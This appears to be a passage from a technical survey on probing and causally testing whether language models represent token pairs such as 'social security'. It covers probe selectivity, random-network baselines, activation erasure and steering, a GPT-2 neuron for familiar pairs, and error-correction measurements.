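To compare the two kinds of probe, the researchers subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the neural network's. This *linear separability gap* was negative on average for both tasks, meaning the linear probe was more selective. The neural network often identified lexemes more accurately than the linear probe, but its advantage was even larger on the random labels. For several models, however, the neural network was more selective on Turkish, especially for lexemes.

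If only a nonlinear probe detects a bigram, the information is present but not linearly accessible. For example, each token's reading may be good enough to classify that token, but the two readings may vary too much for a linear probe to detect the pair by adding them. A nonlinear probe can instead apply a threshold to each reading and compute the AND itself, so its success is even weaker evidence of a pair direction than a linear probe's.

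A nonlinear probe would invalidate the XOR test, because it can compute XOR from a purely additive code. If the linear and nonlinear probes are both close to perfect, their similar accuracy doesn't distinguish an additive code from a direction that represents the pair. Comparing the two probes is most useful across layers. If the linear probe gets worse with depth while the nonlinear one doesn't, the information has probably changed form. A control pair can show whether the nonlinear probe is merely better at memorising.

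### Bigram subnetworks in random models

Chang and Bergen found that random layers can also provide much of what is needed for bigram *predictions*. They searched for a subset of a model's weights that predicts the next token from the current one as bigram statistics would when all other weights in the layers are set to zero. They measured success by the correlation between the subnetwork's surprisal at each token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token) and the surprisal under bigram statistics. The last column below uses the trained embeddings and output matrix with no layers between them.

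| Model | Trained layers and embeddings | Random layers, trained embeddings | All weights random | Trained embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.787 | 0.305 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.896 | 0.628 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.759 | 0.680 |

With trained embeddings and a trained output matrix, random layers contain subnetworks that perform almost as well as those in the fully trained model. The embeddings alone do much worse, so the layers still matter. However, the search for these subnetworks is itself a form of training, because it selects which of up to 805 million weights to keep. It is also very flexible, since the searches behind these results had no penalty on the number of weights kept.

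This experiment is only indirect evidence about input pairs. A model can predict what follows "social" without information about an earlier token, so the experiment doesn't test whether random attention brings the previous token to "security" or whether random neurons combine the two. It also measures the model's output rather than what a linear probe can read from the residual stream. It is mainly relevant to bigram probes because it shows that testing only a fully random model can greatly understate what random layers do with trained embeddings. A study should therefore include both a fully random model and one with trained embeddings and random layers.

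Trained models also depend on the subnetworks that this search finds. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959. Removing it severely damaged the model's predictions and made the model generate repetitions of a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. A search can therefore succeed in a random network and still find something important in a trained one.

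### Why readable in a random network doesn't mean useless

Hänni and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a probe may find features the model never uses. They also conclude that real networks may compute ANDs in much the way the theorem describes, because random initialisation already makes them available. If the AND of "social" and "security" is readable at the start of training, a later layer only has to learn the right weights to use it. Newgas likewise treats the readout in the toy model as a stand-in for either a probe or later layers that need the pairs.

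If a random network matches the trained model's score, the probe result doesn't show that training created the feature or that the model doesn't use it. Training may have strengthened a signal that was already readable, but a probe's AUC can't show this if it was close to 1 before training.

A researcher could look for such strengthening by probing checkpoints saved during training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* did this for lexemes in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. As training continued, accuracy tended to fall while selectivity gradually rose, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change. For bigrams, the researcher could measure the interaction contrast at each checkpoint, relative to the noise in the activations. If the contrast grows much more for "social security" than for arbitrary pairs with equally readable tokens, training has strengthened that pair in particular.

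## Does the model use the direction that the probe finds?

A probe can't show whether the model uses the direction, because it reads the activations without changing them. Testing this requires changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the model's predictions change as if the pair had been added or removed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the probe direction of a single token pair. The available evidence comes from other features and from a small circuit in GPT-2 that detects familiar pairs.

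Models hold a lot of information they don't need for the current answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream could also read the sphere's size and material and the colours of the background objects, mostly with near-perfect accuracy, although the answer didn't depend on them. A general-purpose model may benefit from keeping such details, since the next question could be about anything in the image.

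### What a successful probe supports

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The last column applies them to "social security".

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a baseline that ignores the activations | A probe beats a classifier that sees only the surrounding text |
| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value within a stated error | A linear readout gives 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise, with little error |
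| L3, identification | The researcher has found the feature's own direction | The researcher knows the vector that the pair adds |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour | A sum of feature vectors, including the pair's, gives the same predictions |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Erasing the pair changes the next word, through the layers said to read it |
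| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts experiments that it wasn't fitted to | An account of the circuit predicts the effect of a new intervention |

Shi and colleagues place a successful probe at L1 or L2. For bigrams, a high AUC isn't enough to establish even L2, because their criterion is the share of variance that the decoder explains. With an additive code, for instance, a probe can reach a perfect AUC even though no linear readout recovers the pair's value accurately.

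The levels aren't strictly ordered. A researcher could know the pair's exact vector (L3) without knowing whether any later layer reads it (L5).

### Testing "social security" by intervention

A causal test needs a behaviour that depends on the pair. After "social security", the next word is often "benefits", while "adviser" is more likely after "national security". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "benefits" minus that of "adviser". This preference could come partly from "social" alone, so the researcher should measure it on all four combinations of tokens and compute

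$$M = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

with the same subscripts as in the interaction contrast. $M$ removes whatever each token contributes separately. If it is close to zero before any intervention, the chosen words don't reveal a response to the pair, and the researcher needs different ones.

**Erasing the direction.** Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 along the direction in question, and let $c$ be the average reading on hard negatives. The researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

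$$h' = h - (\langle d, h\rangle - c)\,d$$

so that every text gives the reading of a typical hard negative. If $M$ stays the same, that counts against use.

If $M$ falls, the researcher still has to check whether the erasure weakened the single-token signals. Suppose the code is additive, with "social" adding $(1,0)$ and "security" adding $(0,1)$, and a later MLP computes the pair from these two signals. The probe direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and erasing it changes the pair's activation from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. This halves both token signals, so the MLP may no longer detect the pair. $M$ would then fall even though the activations never contained a pair direction.

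To avoid this, the researcher can make $d$ orthogonal to the two probe vectors for the single tokens, which leaves nothing to erase in the additive example. The researcher can then confirm that both single-token probes still work after the erasure. Predictions after "national security" and "social media" should also stay about the same.

The model may use the direction even if erasing it has no effect, because the model may have other routes to the same information. A later attention head can fetch "social" again from its original position, so the researcher should repeat the erasure at every later layer. Small effects are hard to interpret for the same reason. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues disabled a neuron that detects French text. The loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

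A researcher can test whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the activations where the pair is absent. For example, they can add the vector at "security" in "national security" and check whether "benefits" becomes more likely. The vector should be about as long as the pair's natural effect on the activations, because a very large vector can change predictions in ways that never occur in ordinary text. If the vector has no more effect than random vectors of the same length, that is evidence against the model using the direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares each direction with 100 random ones and with 10 built from irrelevant pairs of tokens.

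Here too, the added vector may merely strengthen the signal that the previous token is "social", so the single-token probes should give the same readings before and after. The researcher should also measure the general disruption. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, do this with a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

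Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probability distributions without and with the intervention, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Directions are compared at equal $K$ so that none looks better just because it disturbs the model more.

**Exchanging activations between matched examples.** The researcher runs the model on "she applied for social security" and "she applied for national security" and copies the activation at "security" from one run into the other. Copying the whole vector transfers everything that differs between the runs, including the identity of the previous token. A more specific test copies only the reading along $d$:

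$$h' = h + (\langle d, h_{\text{source}}\rangle - \langle d, h\rangle)\,d$$

If this leaves the prediction unchanged while copying the whole vector changes it, the model relies on something other than $d$.

The test needs both kinds of hard negatives. A direction that carries only "the previous token is *social*" has an effect when the other text is "national security", but not when it is "social media", because both texts have the same previous token. A direction that mixes the two token signals passes both versions of the test, so the single-token readings need checking again.

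Vectors built from averages can pass tests like these. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to choose the right name. For each relevant property, such as the position of a name, the researchers took the average activation for each value and subtracted the overall average. Replacing the activations with sums of these vectors preserved the model's behaviour, and removing the vectors impaired it. Editing two of the vectors had much the same effect as exchanging activations. But earlier work had already identified the relevant properties of this task, and nobody has done the same for bigrams.

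### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

Adding a vector to change a model's behaviour is called steering. A probe vector can be a poor choice for it, because its weights also cancel other features. In terms of the vectors for the pair and for the topic "government", the earlier probe $(1, -0.75)$ equals

$$1.56 \times (1, 0) - 0.94 \times (0.6, 0.8)$$

Adding it therefore strengthens the pair but also removes most of the topic "government", which probably makes "benefits" less likely.

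Sadeghi and Becker tested this conflict on a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for features that vary within the classes, as a good probe does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of means. The experiments covered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that worked best for steering was nearer the difference of means than the one that worked best for probing. All the directions were calculated from this formula, so a trained logistic probe could behave somewhat differently.

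The difference of means isn't always a good steering vector either. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The difference of means also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model invent answers more often. Galeone and colleagues think it captured differences in how the prompts were built. A direction taken from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot" did produce refusals, and it was almost orthogonal to the difference of means (cosine similarity −0.06).

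The same model also normally puts JSON, a data format, inside code markers. A single direction, built from the output weights of two tokens, detected this behaviour and, when added to the activation, stopped it in every test. The added vector needed to be only 0.6% as long as the activation.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes a way to predict where steering will work. The method applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer and measures how often the correct next token already ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect in each of five models. A trained logistic probe was much less informative, since it was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

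According to Billa, a steering vector works if the output matrix turns it into a higher score for the desired token. One exception is gender, where the score was fairly high but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012, apparently because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4.

This method can miss directions that the model uses for something else. For example, a pair direction might affect the prediction only through a neuron in the next layer and several further steps. Its score would then be close to zero even though the model depends on it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a 0% success rate across several models for steering along probe directions for hallucination, and concludes that these directions correlate with the process that produces hallucinations but don't drive it. The result rules them out as simple controls, but a later layer might still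 use them for another purpose.

### How GPT-2 recognises familiar pairs

Another approach is to look for the parts of the model that read the two tokens. A 2025 blog post, *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, does this for the first layer of GPT-2 small to find out how the model distinguishes familiar pairs such as "Social Security" from unfamiliar ones such as "Shark car".

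In a revised version, *localising recognition*, the author used three of five familiar pairs and three of five unfamiliar pairs to select neurons, and held back the rest. Only one neuron in the first layer, number 2946, was active on all the familiar pairs and almost inactive on the unfamiliar ones. Its activation is typically about 2 on a familiar pair.

The two tokens reach this neuron as separate contributions. The current token's embedding arrives directly, with help from two heads that mostly respond to the current token. The previous token arrives through head 7, which attends only to nearby positions. With current token $b$, the neuron's input is roughly

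$$s(b) + \sum_j \alpha_j\, c(t_j)$$

where $s(b)$ is the current token's contribution, $\alpha_j$ is head 7's attention to position $j$, and $c(t_j)$ is what the token there contributes when the head attends to it. Tokens that often begin a familiar pair have a high $c$, and filler words have a negative one.

The head's contribution differs between familiar and unfamiliar pairs because its attention weights differ. On a familiar pair, head 7 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but on an unfamiliar one it spreads its attention over about five tokens. Suppose $c$ is 3 for "Social" and −1 for the words around it. The head contributes $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 = 2.6$ with 90% of its attention on "Social", but $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 = -0.2$ with 20% on each of five tokens.

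The author checked this account by using it to find new pairs from the weights alone. About a million of GPT-2's 2.5 billion possible pairs had attention scores far above average, and the author kept those with a large predicted effect on neuron 2946. The list includes "Wall Street", "Hong Kong" and "ice cream", but also "Marshall Kong" and "Capitol dioxide". The author estimates that at least half the pairs are real. Some errors are to be expected, because head 7 compares tokens through a matrix of rank 64, which can't store an arbitrary list of pairs. False matches that hardly ever occur in text also add little to the training loss.

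Finding real pairs beyond the original ten is a modest success at L6, because the account predicted something it wasn't fitted to. It also shows that a component of the model reads both tokens together. But the posts don't report disabling the neuron, so they don't show whether the model's predictions depend on it. The author suggests that the neuron helps the model ignore interference from unfamiliar pairs. Testing this would require disabling several neurons at once, because neuron 2946 is one of a group that behave alike.

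Neuron 2946 also responds to familiar pairs in general, and to other things, rather than to one particular pair. It resembles the neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found to score well without responding most strongly to their pair. A probe trained against odd negatives such as "purple security" might rely on a general signal like this. If so, adding the probe's vector elsewhere would make a pair look familiar without making it look like "social security".

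### Error correction as a possible mark of a feature

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) look for signs that a model treats some directions differently from others. They start from Hänni and colleagues' theory that a network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference without suppressing the features themselves. Such a network should respond more strongly to a push along a feature's direction than to a push along a mixture of features.

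In the main experiment, they rotate a layer 2 activation of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how much the activations near the end of the model change. Small rotations have almost no effect. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the change passes a set threshold for two separate directions. For a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, they fit the threshold angle $\alpha$ with

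$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

A mixture works as well as either pure direction if $p = 2$, but it needs a larger perturbation if $p > 2$. Superposition requires the response to favour more directions than the space has dimensions, which is impossible with $p = 2$.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
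|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept, such as gender or a language | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for concepts also held in five other models. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the tested direction away from them. Imperfect estimates of the features could therefore explain why the values in language models are lower.

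The effect is small, though. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as for either direction alone, which is about 6% more at $p = 2.42$ and 12% more at $p = 3$. The researchers also accept that the resistance to small pushes may be a general robustness that the model learns in training rather than error correction, although this alone wouldn't explain why concept directions differ from random ones.

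Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They call this result preliminary and conclude that $p > 2$ appears to be necessary but not sufficient for identifying a feature.

The same experiments complicate Billa's finding about early layers. Steering along the "poverty" direction at layer 2 made Gemma 2 9B write about a man with no money for food, though it took a 30-degree rotation, which moves the activation by about half its length. Early directions can therefore affect the output, at least for broad themes and under strong steering.

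They did not test token pairs, but their method would suit such a test. If the code is additive, the probe vector for "social security" is a mixture of two token directions. If the model treats each token as a feature, a push along the probe vector should have to be slightly larger than one along either token direction to produce the same response, after correcting for how sensitive the model is to each direction. If the pair has its own direction, mixing that direction with the direction of another pair, such as "credit card", should weaken the response in the same way. Because the expected differences are only about 5%, the test would need many pairs and many starting texts.
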